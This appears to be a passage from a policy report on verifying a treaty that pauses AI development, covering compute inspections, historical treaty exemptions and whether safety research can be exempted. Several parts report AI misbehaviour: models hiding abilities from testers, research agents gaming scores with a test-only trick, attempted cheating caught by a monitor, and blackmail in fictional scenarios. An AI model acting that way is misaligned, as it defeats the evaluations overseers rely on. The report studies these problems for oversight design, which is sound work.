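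A limit on the network looks more promising. Chips that train a model together continually exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model mostly takes in and sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could still run existing models, but the groups could not efficiently train a new one together. If each chip were an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, a single group would need about 228 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only five and a half hours to reach 10^21.

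The slow links need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to install and monitor them. Inspectors would not have to see any code, so little information would leak. Power sensors for this purpose and reliable estimates of how much power a given job should use still need development. The sensors would probably leak a moderate amount of information, since a rival could learn when an intelligence agency was unusually busy.

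The most intrusive option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared job. Some versions could fit on existing hardware, but Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis as unsolved engineering problems. The copied data might include the secrets the host wants to protect, so the analysis would have to happen inside a secure system that released only the result.

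### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating some of the work. During a training run, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, load the saved model, code and data onto separate computers, and rerun the training to check whether it produces the next saved copy. If an operator had declared 5% of the intervals falsely, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

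This assumes that repeating a job always exposes a false declaration, which nobody can yet guarantee. Identical jobs can give slightly different results on different runs, and Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems. Both governments must also be confident that the computers give correct results and don't leak information, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

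The leakage risk is also the highest of any method here, because the code, the data and the model all have to enter the shared computers. Fortune describes a related worry inside intelligence agencies, which normally give analysts only the secrets they need. A model that has learned an agency's secrets could undermine this separation, so a saved copy of the model might be as sensitive as the files it was trained on. A partial solution is to build the trusted computers on the host's own territory, have both sides guard them, and let only the verdict leave. But a host that trained models on its most secret data would probably refuse even this.

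### Automated review and logs

Software could examine material that human inspectors are not allowed to see. In one version Scher discusses, an AI system screens all of an organisation's code, experiment records and research documents, and reports only findings relevant to compliance. It might report, for example, that a program contains a new training method, without revealing the method. The OPCW's restricted software for chemists works on a similar principle.

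AI systems already review code for bugs and security flaws, so this approach is closer to use than it would have been a few years ago. The remaining obstacle is trust between rivals. Scher notes that inspectors would have to confirm that the right review takes place every time, and that the reviewing system is competent, is not open to manipulation and is not trying to sabotage the check. Both governments would also have to agree on which system to use. The risk of leaks is low if the system can give only a few fixed answers and runs on a machine that nobody can take away. The risk rises if inspectors can ask it their own questions.

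Attested logs would make some of these problems easier, because inspectors could confirm that the review had covered every program. NVIDIA's chips already have some of the necessary security features, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can withstand a well-resourced state. They describe a secure processor, attached to existing chips, that could compare a chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into the chips themselves, and expected these mechanisms to take another two to five years.

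Until such tools are ready, inspectors would have to rely more on physical access, which operators of classified sites most want to limit. Article VII(5)'s lighter treatment therefore depends on technology that mostly does not exist yet. If governments signed the draft now, the Technical Body would have to choose between sending more foreign inspectors into classified buildings, ordering the machines shut down, and accepting weak assurance, and it would probably face strong pressure to choose the last.

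Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology. The MIRI draft protects public officials and contractors who report violations. This would help at a military site, where the staff may be the only people who know what the computers do. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective such programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. People selected for secret military work are likely to be more loyal than most.

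### Research by models that are already trained

Nearly all these methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than the misuse of an old one. Scher and colleagues agree that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. In August 2025 they judged that this mattered little so far, because models did not obviously seem able to advance the research much by themselves. That judgement is out of date, because AI systems have since taken over most of the coding at the leading companies.

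A classified data centre that only runs existing models could therefore pass most of these checks while AI agents there designed better training methods. The agents would produce mainly text and code, which could pass through the slow network links, and they could test many of their ideas in experiments too small to show up in compute accounting. Detecting this would require a person or an automated system to read what the models write. Scher lists such monitoring as a possible method, and at a commercial site it would resemble the checks AI companies already make for dangerous uses. At an intelligence agency, the models' outputs may be the most secret material there, so automated review with very limited output is probably the only monitoring the agency would consider.

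Inspectors could expect the most cooperation at sites still under construction. In Brazil, nuclear inspectors began work on a naval reactor before the sensitive equipment arrived, and much of the classified computing that American companies announced in 2025 and 2026 was at a similar stage. Architects could put AI chips in halls separate from other secret equipment, and give each hall its own power supply and room for inspectors' devices. This would be cheaper than rebuilding a working site later, and the host would have fewer unrelated secrets to hide during inspections.

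## How have exemptions for research and defence been used?

If an agreement exempts defence or safety research, the same experiment can be allowed or forbidden depending on its purpose. Even inspectors with full access to a data centre might then be unable to tell whether the work there was lawful. Governments have argued about purpose under older treaties for decades, including in disputes over nuclear explosions, biological defence, chemicals for police use and scientific whaling. In all these disputes, the state that wanted the exemption was the first to decide whether it applied.

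### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

In the 1950s and 1960s, many engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives for civilian jobs such as digging canals. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested the idea, and Article V of the NPT promised other members a share of any benefits. A "peaceful nuclear explosion" was therefore respectable when India began to plan one.

Canada supplied India's CIRUS research reactor on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. The agreement contained minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive. India insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives, while American officials considered India's plans "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability.

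On 18 May 1974 India detonated a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called the explosion peaceful. According to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*, the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor and the design resembled Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. According to the Nuclear Museum, Raja Ramanna, who led the team, conceded years later that India had tested a bomb and that the explosion was "not all that peaceful".

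India had not joined the NPT, so the legal dispute was about its promise to Canada. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment accused India of cheating on that promise, according to Dawn. Ramanna's admission supports the charge, but in 1974 India could reply that the superpowers also called some of their explosions peaceful. No inspection could have settled whether India's explosion was peaceful, because an explosive for digging canals is physically much the same as a bomb. India did not test again until 1998, and *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes the years up to 1983 as a period of "nuclear inaction". This restraint slightly supports India's claim, but India had still learned how to make a bomb.

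Canada soon stopped helping India's nuclear programme, and the United States halted nuclear exports to India a few years later. The NPT already barred its non-nuclear members from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, and later rules closed the gap by also covering explosives whatever their purpose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to India's test, made buyers promise not to use what they bought for explosives of any kind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, but it has never come into force, and its members could agree by consensus to allow peaceful ones.

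Governments could give up the exemption for civilian nuclear explosions with little loss because such explosions had turned out to be of little use. They would lose far more by giving up vaccine research or medical chemistry. The penalties on India also eased. In 2005 President Bush promised India full civil nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction.

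### American biodefence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a more careful exemption. Article I(1) forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins unless both the type and the amount are justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example with vaccines. Article I(2) bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for protection. Neither paragraph mentions research.

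On 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. The agency feared that someone was selling such bomblets abroad, and had failed to obtain a real one.
- In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether the purchases would give a terrorist away.
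- In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered to resist their own country's vaccine. It would then test the American vaccine against the strain.

The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, defended the work that day. She argued that the convention allows "purely defensive" work with small quantities of a known agent, and said that government lawyers had reviewed the projects (International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001). Officials had disagreed about Clear Vision. One at the State Department held that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Miller and colleagues also found that nobody had told the White House about the germ factory.

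Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, tests each project against the wording of Article I. Jefferson is the easiest to defend, because the plan was to make no more than a gram of a strain that already existed elsewhere, to improve a vaccine. Bacchus produced two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, and Enemark considers it questionable because the factory might count as equipment designed for hostile use. That reading seems strained for ordinary commercial equipment, although the particles were the right size for people to inhale.

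Clear Vision is much harder to defend, and on the wording of the convention it was probably a breach. Enemark argues that "designed" describes an object and not its owner's plans. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. The CIA's best reply was that its model lacked a fuse and other parts, but Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, points out that the testers must have set the model off somehow to see how it spread its contents. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". Yet Enemark also cites Leonard's explanation that the negotiators never meant to permit delivery devices for defence.

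American law may have encouraged the looser reading. The statute implementing the convention exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes, but the convention itself does not. Official views had also shifted since 1989, when the commander of the Army's infectious-disease institute told the Senate that the convention clearly prohibited work on stability, dissemination and delivery systems for a weapon.

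No international body ruled on the projects. The convention has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States has a veto there. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that European governments stayed silent in public, although one official worried that other countries could now more easily pass off their own work as biodefence. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the disclosure, softened criticism. Clear Vision had already ended, but the Pentagon approved the anthrax work in October, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

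The European official's worry was reasonable. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both described large weapons programmes as defensive, and the Soviet Union hid its programme behind a state company that supposedly made vaccines. The American projects were far smaller and probably had the purpose officials claimed. But a government that defends a secret bomblet by citing its good intentions will find it hard to reject the same argument from a rival.

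### Knockout gas in a Moscow theatre

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The types and quantities must fit the purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Tear gas is the obvious example, but the word "including" suggests that police may use other chemicals.

In October 2002, armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol and then stormed it. The aerosol contained a drug related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid that doctors use as an anaesthetic. The US State Department, quoted in LatestLY's *Nations Vote 85-10 for Ban on Developing Aerosol Nerve Agents* (2021), put the hostage death toll at 129. Russia's health minister argued that the drug was not lethal in itself. Ending a siege is clearly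 law enforcement, and the militants had explosives and were threatening to kill everyone inside, so the decision to use the aerosol was at least understandable.

It was much more doubtful that this type of chemical suited the purpose. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose to each patient and watches their breathing, which nobody can do for hundreds of people in a theatre. The OPCW's scientific advisers later explained that such drugs can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need it to work quickly. The advisers also concluded that the drugs are not riot control agents, because they act mainly on the brain and spinal cord and can do more than temporarily irritate the senses.

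The members took 19 years to act on the problem. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records their decision that this use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Fifty-two countries sponsored the text. Switzerland (2022) said it had requested a roll-call vote because consensus did not seem possible, and the decision passed by 85 votes to 10.

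Russia voted against the decision. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, argued that it contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned, according to TASS. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. But the decision doesn't affect those uses, because it covers only aerosols for law enforcement. A list of banned drugs would also have encouraged police forces to choose one that wasn't on it.

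Shulgin's claim that the decision conflicts with the convention is harder to dismiss. The members interpreted the treaty by majority vote without amending it, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound. The State Department overstated the vote's effect when it said that the vote had effectively ended the exemption. Police may still use tear gas, and the decision mentions only aerosol delivery of the drugs.

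### Whaling for science

On paper, the 1946 whaling convention gives governments even more freedom. Article VIII lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever other conditions it "thinks fit". These catches are exempt from the rest of the convention, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

The International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the next year. Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation established for the purpose. The programme initially caught about 300 minke whales a year, far fewer than the 1,941 that Japanese whalers had taken there in the 1985–86 season, according to the commission's *Total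 Catches*. It killed more than 6,700 over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

Australia took Japan to court in 2010 over its whaling programme JARPA II, which Japan said was scientific research and therefore exempt. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly be called scientific research, but decided by 12 votes to 4 that the permits for it were not "for purposes of" scientific research.

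The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation, in the use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. A government's own opinion could not settle the matter. The judges declined to define scientific research or to rule on whether Japan's objectives were important, and they disregarded the private motives of officials. They said that selling whale meat did not by itself disqualify a programme, but that a government could not kill more whales than the research justified in order to fund the research.

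JARPA II failed on the second question for several reasons. Japan had roughly doubled the minke target although the new programme's aims overlapped considerably with the old one's. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the catch. The planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer Japan's research questions by its own calculations.

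The actual catches weakened Japan's case further. Whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. They took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan still kept the same aims and targets, while saying it could get meaningful results from a much smaller catch. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

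In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, one of the four dissenters thought it contradictory to call the programme scientific research and then deny that the permits were for research. Both can be true if the programme killed more whales than its research needed. If a study needs 100 whales and the researchers kill 850, the study may be genuine, but it doesn't explain the other 750. Yusuf also objected that reviewing research plans was the job of the Commission's Scientific Committee, not the Court. The Committee knew more about whales than the judges did, but it could only comment on a permit, not refuse one.

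The judges ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan complied, and its whalers killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then started a new programme there with a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60% below the old target, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research. Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) quotes an expert report that concluded the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling". Several governments protested jointly, according to MerrionStreet, the Irish government's news service.

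Australia had been able to sue Japan because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In October 2015 Japan withdrew its acceptance for disputes about research on "living resources of the sea" (Government of Japan, 2015), so Australia could not sue again on the same basis. Japan said such disputes belonged under the procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but no country brought a case there.

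In 2019 Japan left the Whaling Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and began commercial whaling in its own waters. According to Hakai Magazine, the World Wildlife Fund estimated that Japan's research whaling had killed more than 16,000 animals since 1987. The commercial industry is still operating. Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026) reported that the industry's new factory ship called at Hakata in August 2026 to encourage people to eat whale meat.

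### What made the exemptions easier to police

| Exemption | Limit on type or quantity | What other states could see | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions, India 1974 | None | The explosion itself | None |
| Biological defence | Must fit the purpose | Yearly declarations, often incomplete | Security Council, subject to a veto |
| Chemicals for law enforcement | Must fit the purpose | Declarations of riot control agents only | A vote of the members |
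| Research whaling | Whatever the government "thinks fit" | Proposed permits, catches and research results | International Court of Justice, until Japan withdrew its consent |

The whaling convention had the most permissive wording, but it was the only one that led to a binding judgment against a government. Written limits on type and quantity therefore matter less than whether someone outside the government can apply them. The biological convention's wording would have supported a strong case against Clear Vision, but no court could hear it.

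Quantity is also easier to judge for some activities than others. Anyone with the catch records can count whales and compare the total with a research plan, and computing power can be counted in a similar way. But germs multiply, so a gram of anthrax can soon become a large stock. Zanders and colleagues explain that this is partly why negotiators of a proposed inspection protocol for the biological convention looked at what a country's facilities could do instead of setting limits on quantity.

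Letting a government issue permits to its own researchers is a weakness, but Japan's permits did leave a written record. The convention's rules required Japan to submit proposed permits for scientific review before issuing them, and to report its catches and results. The judges found that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans, but much of the evidence against it came from its own documents.

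Members of the biological convention have only a political commitment to describe their defence programmes each year. The United States usually gave more detail than most, but it had not declared Clear Vision or Bacchus. Rosenberg suggests that officials assumed they had to declare only the Pentagon's official biodefence programme, although the CIA and other agencies were doing similar work. A duty to declare all such work, whichever agency does it, would avoid this gap.

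The proposed protocol would have made declarations compulsory and allowed up to 120 random visits a year worldwide, with no more than seven in any country. The United States rejected it in July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper revealed the projects. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection, but in the same briefing he listed the exposure of biodefence capabilities among the protocol's faults.

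The American government worried that full declarations would show enemies where its defences were weak, but that exceptions for secret work would let violators hide banned work. Managed access would solve only part of this problem, because inspectors would need to see evidence that the army needed to keep secret, such as a strain that defeats its vaccine.

Rosenberg and several non-governmental organisations proposed a compromise in 2002, under which governments would disclose the types and locations of their biodefence work but could keep the results confidential. Under such a rule, other countries could have objected to the bomblet before the CIA tested it. Disclosure would probably have done little harm to American security, since the Pentagon said after the newspaper report that it had lost no critical information.

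## Can safety research be exempted without exempting capability research?

Safety research includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as well as evaluations of what a system can and will do, and methods for catching a system that misbehaves. Capability research tries to make systems better at tasks in general. Supporters of an AI agreement want safety research to continue, but it uses much the same tools as the capability research they want to stop. This would create roughly the same problem for the agreement as biodefence does for the Biological Weapons Convention.

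### Why a pause needs safety research

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt in the MIRI draft once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems. If the halt also stopped alignment research, nobody could build that record. People who want to slow AI development rather than halt it have a similar reason to protect safety work, since the extra time helps little if nobody uses it for that work.

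In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Their letter didn't cover what companies should do with the chips and staff that a slowdown would free. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed that the government encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work once automated research passed an agreed risk threshold. Some resources would go to spreading existing AI more widely, and some to research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences.

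Under this plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The Institute does not ask companies to commit to the guidelines. It also does not explain how to tell the two kinds of work apart, so a company could largely satisfy the guidelines by renaming a capability team as a safety team.

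### Exemptions in the MIRI draft

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the Technical Body authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An approved project could exceed the training cap of 10^24 FLOP under the Body's supervision. The Body could grant a presumption of approval for projects between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

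Testers who want to know the most a model can do often have to train it further on the task, partly because it might hide its ability. Scher expects tests of a model's ability to do AI research to include such training. A genuine safety evaluation could therefore produce a model that is better at AI research.

The exception also mentions evaluations but not alignment research, which would have to qualify as another "safe" activity. Article VIII has no exception for alignment either, so the draft would restrict a new alignment method that significantly improved general-purpose models. Because of the whitelist, the Technical Body would apparently also have to list a new alignment technique before researchers could test it above 10^22 FLOP. The draft thus closes most of the loophole, but largely leaves the Body to decide which alignment research is allowed.

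### Setting aside computing for safety

The most detailed proposals for protecting safety work come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the employees' letter. The group, which forecasts AI development, expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own research than regulators do and most projects will probably involve both kinds.

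One of its four options tries to avoid distinguishing safety research from capability research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They would have to publish the results of the safety research and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety allocation for capability research would therefore pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

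To forecast the effects, the group assumes that the safety allocation would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing on capability research would, doubling the effective capability effort from 5% to 10%. This figure is an assumption, but it shows that even supporters of a large safety allocation expect considerable spillover.

Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Its simplest option is a full pause, in which computing either serves outside customers or sits idle, leaving none for safety research. The group would prefer to add a safety allocation, but admits that this would make the pause harder to enforce.

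### Alignment methods that made models more useful

In 2023 OpenAI compared two ways of training a model to solve maths problems. One rewarded a correct final answer, and the other, called process supervision, rewarded each correct step. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presented the second as an alignment method because it encourages a model to reason in ways that people have approved and can follow. Safer methods often reduce performance, and this reduction is called an "alignment tax". In maths, process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning it improved the model's performance.

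OpenAI considered this good news, because companies adopt a safety method more readily if it also improves their products. Under an agreement that restricted capability research, the same result would be a reason to forbid the method. A critic objected, in a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, that the experiments tested only capabilities and that the link to safety was an analogy. That description of the experiments seems fair, although the method may still help with safety.

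Automated alignment research makes the overlap between safety and capability research more obvious. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a standard alignment problem: how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for future AI that is smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

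Each agent had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code and access to a server that scored its ideas. None of this is specific to safety. If the server had scored coding ability instead, the same agents would have been doing capability research. The Institute for Progress cites the experiment as evidence that AI systems are getting better at AI research in general.

The score also measures how well the strong model performs its tasks. The method adds little where correct answers are plentiful, because a developer could train on them, but it would add much more where they are scarce. Anthropic suggests using such methods to improve Claude's ability to plan research projects, which would help with alignment but also be a big step towards automating the rest of AI research.

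Anthropic's later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, provides the best evidence that the two kinds of work can be separated. Claude agents worked separately on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, they searched the literature, proposed methods, trained a model and tested it. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score without lowering the general capabilities that Anthropic tested.

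Anthropic rejected methods that reduced those capabilities because it wanted safe models that were still useful. A safety exemption would need the opposite check, rejecting methods that raised capabilities too much. The same tests could detect such increases, but only in the limited set of abilities they covered, so an improvement elsewhere could go unnoticed.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

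An agreement might exempt work that improves scores on a recognised safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed why this is risky. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

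| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
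| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table were therefore at least as good at measuring capability as a typical capability test. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But the last two benchmarks show that greater capability did not improve every kind of behaviour.

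Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability (1 would be a perfect correlation). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and also among the most inclined to act dangerously.

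*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) reports results from four agent-safety benchmarks run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged across safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. A company seeking an exemption could therefore choose the measure that made its work look least like capability research.

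Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. Correlations based on a few dozen models, including the 2024 correlations, therefore deserve some caution.

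A more basic problem with using any of these figures to decide on an exemption is that they compare different models, so they show whether more capable models are safer. An exemption depends instead on whether a particular piece of safety work makes a model more capable. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the new method and test both versions for safety and capability.

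### A reward model "for safety"

Suppose a company's coding assistant often claims to have finished work that it hasn't. The company wants to fix this by improving its reward model, which grades the assistant's answers during training. It asks for a safety exemption and puts 200 AI agents on the project. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The company estimates in its plan that 300 experiments will be enough. The agents run 3,000, and in 2,400 of them they record only how well the assistant codes. By the end, false claims have fallen from 20% of tasks to 8%, and correctly completed tasks have risen from 50% to 56%.

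The project qualifies under a **stated-purpose** test because the company wanted fewer false claims and said so in advance. It did get fewer false claims, but with the same description the project would have qualified even if the reward model had only improved the coding.

**Method.** Whether the project is exempt depends on which part of its method the rule mentions. A rule that exempts work on reward models would exempt the whole project, whereas a rule against AI agents running AI research would exclude even the 300 planned experiments. The MIRI whitelist would exclude a new training technique only in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors can check methods fairly easily by reading code, but they can't tell from the code alone how much more capable the assistant will become.

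**Expected effect.** Suppose the rule allows a safety project only if it is expected to raise the completion rate by no more than two points. The actual increase of six points exceeds that limit, but reviewers would have had to decide before anyone knew this. Scher warns that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A small trial would help, but it might miss effects that appear only in larger models.

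The company could also argue that the assistant hasn't become more capable and has only stopped giving up early. This makes little difference to the agreement, because an assistant that finishes more of its work is more useful for AI research.

Agents could also game a numerical limit. In Anthropic's April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. The study's technical report concludes that the main difficulty is now designing tests that agents can improve on without finding tricks that work only on the test (overfitting).

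**Reasonableness.** In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's programme was reasonable in relation to its stated aims. By that standard, the 300 planned experiments pass, but the 2,400 that measured only coding fail because the research didn't need them, just as Japan's research didn't need all the whales it killed. A reviewer could also ask whether the company had considered a method less likely to improve the assistant, such as a separate program that checks the assistant's claims against test results.

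But if the company had run only the 300 experiments and still gained six points, the project would pass the reasonableness test, because all of the work would have served the stated aim. Although the test is good at detecting capability work added to a safety project, it misses safety work that raises capability as a side effect. An agreement meant to address both would need to combine the test with some limit on effects.

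### Weighing the safeguards

To apply the reasonableness test, a reviewer needs a plan to compare the work with. Scher proposes that organisations register plans for sensitive research in advance, with automated review to keep delays short. Registration would prevent some accidental breaches and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. But in the April study, Anthropic found that its agents made much less progress when it prescribed each stage of their work. A registered plan should therefore fix the aim, the measures of success and the total computing, and leave the agents to choose the steps.

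A separate computing budget for safety research limits the damage from misuse without requiring anyone to classify each experiment. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety allocation of about 5%, low enough that regulators could accept companies spending all of it on capabilities. The project would raise the allocation to perhaps 25% once the rules seemed to be producing mainly safety research.

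A budget set as a percentage can still allow a lot of computing. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5% is 5,000 chips. At 40% of top speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in just under six days. That much computing might be tolerable in a domestic slowdown, but it would defeat a cap as strict as the one in the MIRI draft, so a treaty would do better to set the budget in FLOP.

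Outside approval could probably keep up with automated research. In Anthropic's later study, a monitoring agent read every method before the researchers' agents could try it. Anthropic also had a model review about 1,600 transcripts, and the model found attempted cheating in 39. But Anthropic was supervising its own experiment and wanted honest results, whereas a regulator's monitor would be reviewing companies with a commercial reason to get borderline methods approved.

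Whether publication helps depends on the agreement's aim. It makes disguised capability research less profitable, which helps stop one company from racing ahead. But if the aim is to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, publishing a better training method makes matters worse, especially if some countries remain outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project would have auditors make sure companies publish any capability progress from their safety allocation, whereas the MIRI draft forbids the publication of banned research.

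Publication could also make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their best algorithms and production code out of experiments that competitors will see. The project would let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design, while auditors check the full records. Sharing results only with inspectors would protect more secrets but remove much of the deterrent to disguising capability research as safety research, because competitors would no longer benefit from the results.

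A fixed computing budget seems the most dependable of these safeguards because it limits the harm even if reviewers misjudge a project. It works less well against ideas that need very little computing to test.

### Would a narrow exemption stop the work the pause is for?

Many supporters of a slowdown would object that strict limits could stop the research they want the extra time for. Anthropic's April study gives some support to this worry. The agents found their best method using small models, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. If such failures are common, researchers confined to small models may develop safety methods that don't work on large ones. Anthropic cautioned that it had tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method.

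The later study is more encouraging. The methods its agents developed still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked with. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 Anthropic released.

The winning method in that trial used just over 2,000 training examples. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts during training) for each token (a fragment of text). If each example had 2,000 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters, one pass through the examples would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is hundreds of times below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, though it excludes the compute used for the agents and for testing.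 Limits on training compute therefore need not prevent this kind of work on existing models. A ban on automated research would prevent it, and Article VIII might too if the method also improved the model's general abilities.

Supporters of restrictions disagree more deeply about whether alignment research needs models more capable than today's. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. An agreement would then have to let capabilities keep growing, either under an exemption or at a slow enough pace. Scher and colleagues consider relying on such help an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem. They think researchers can do enough with existing models and small experiments, so a narrow exemption would hinder alignment research much less.

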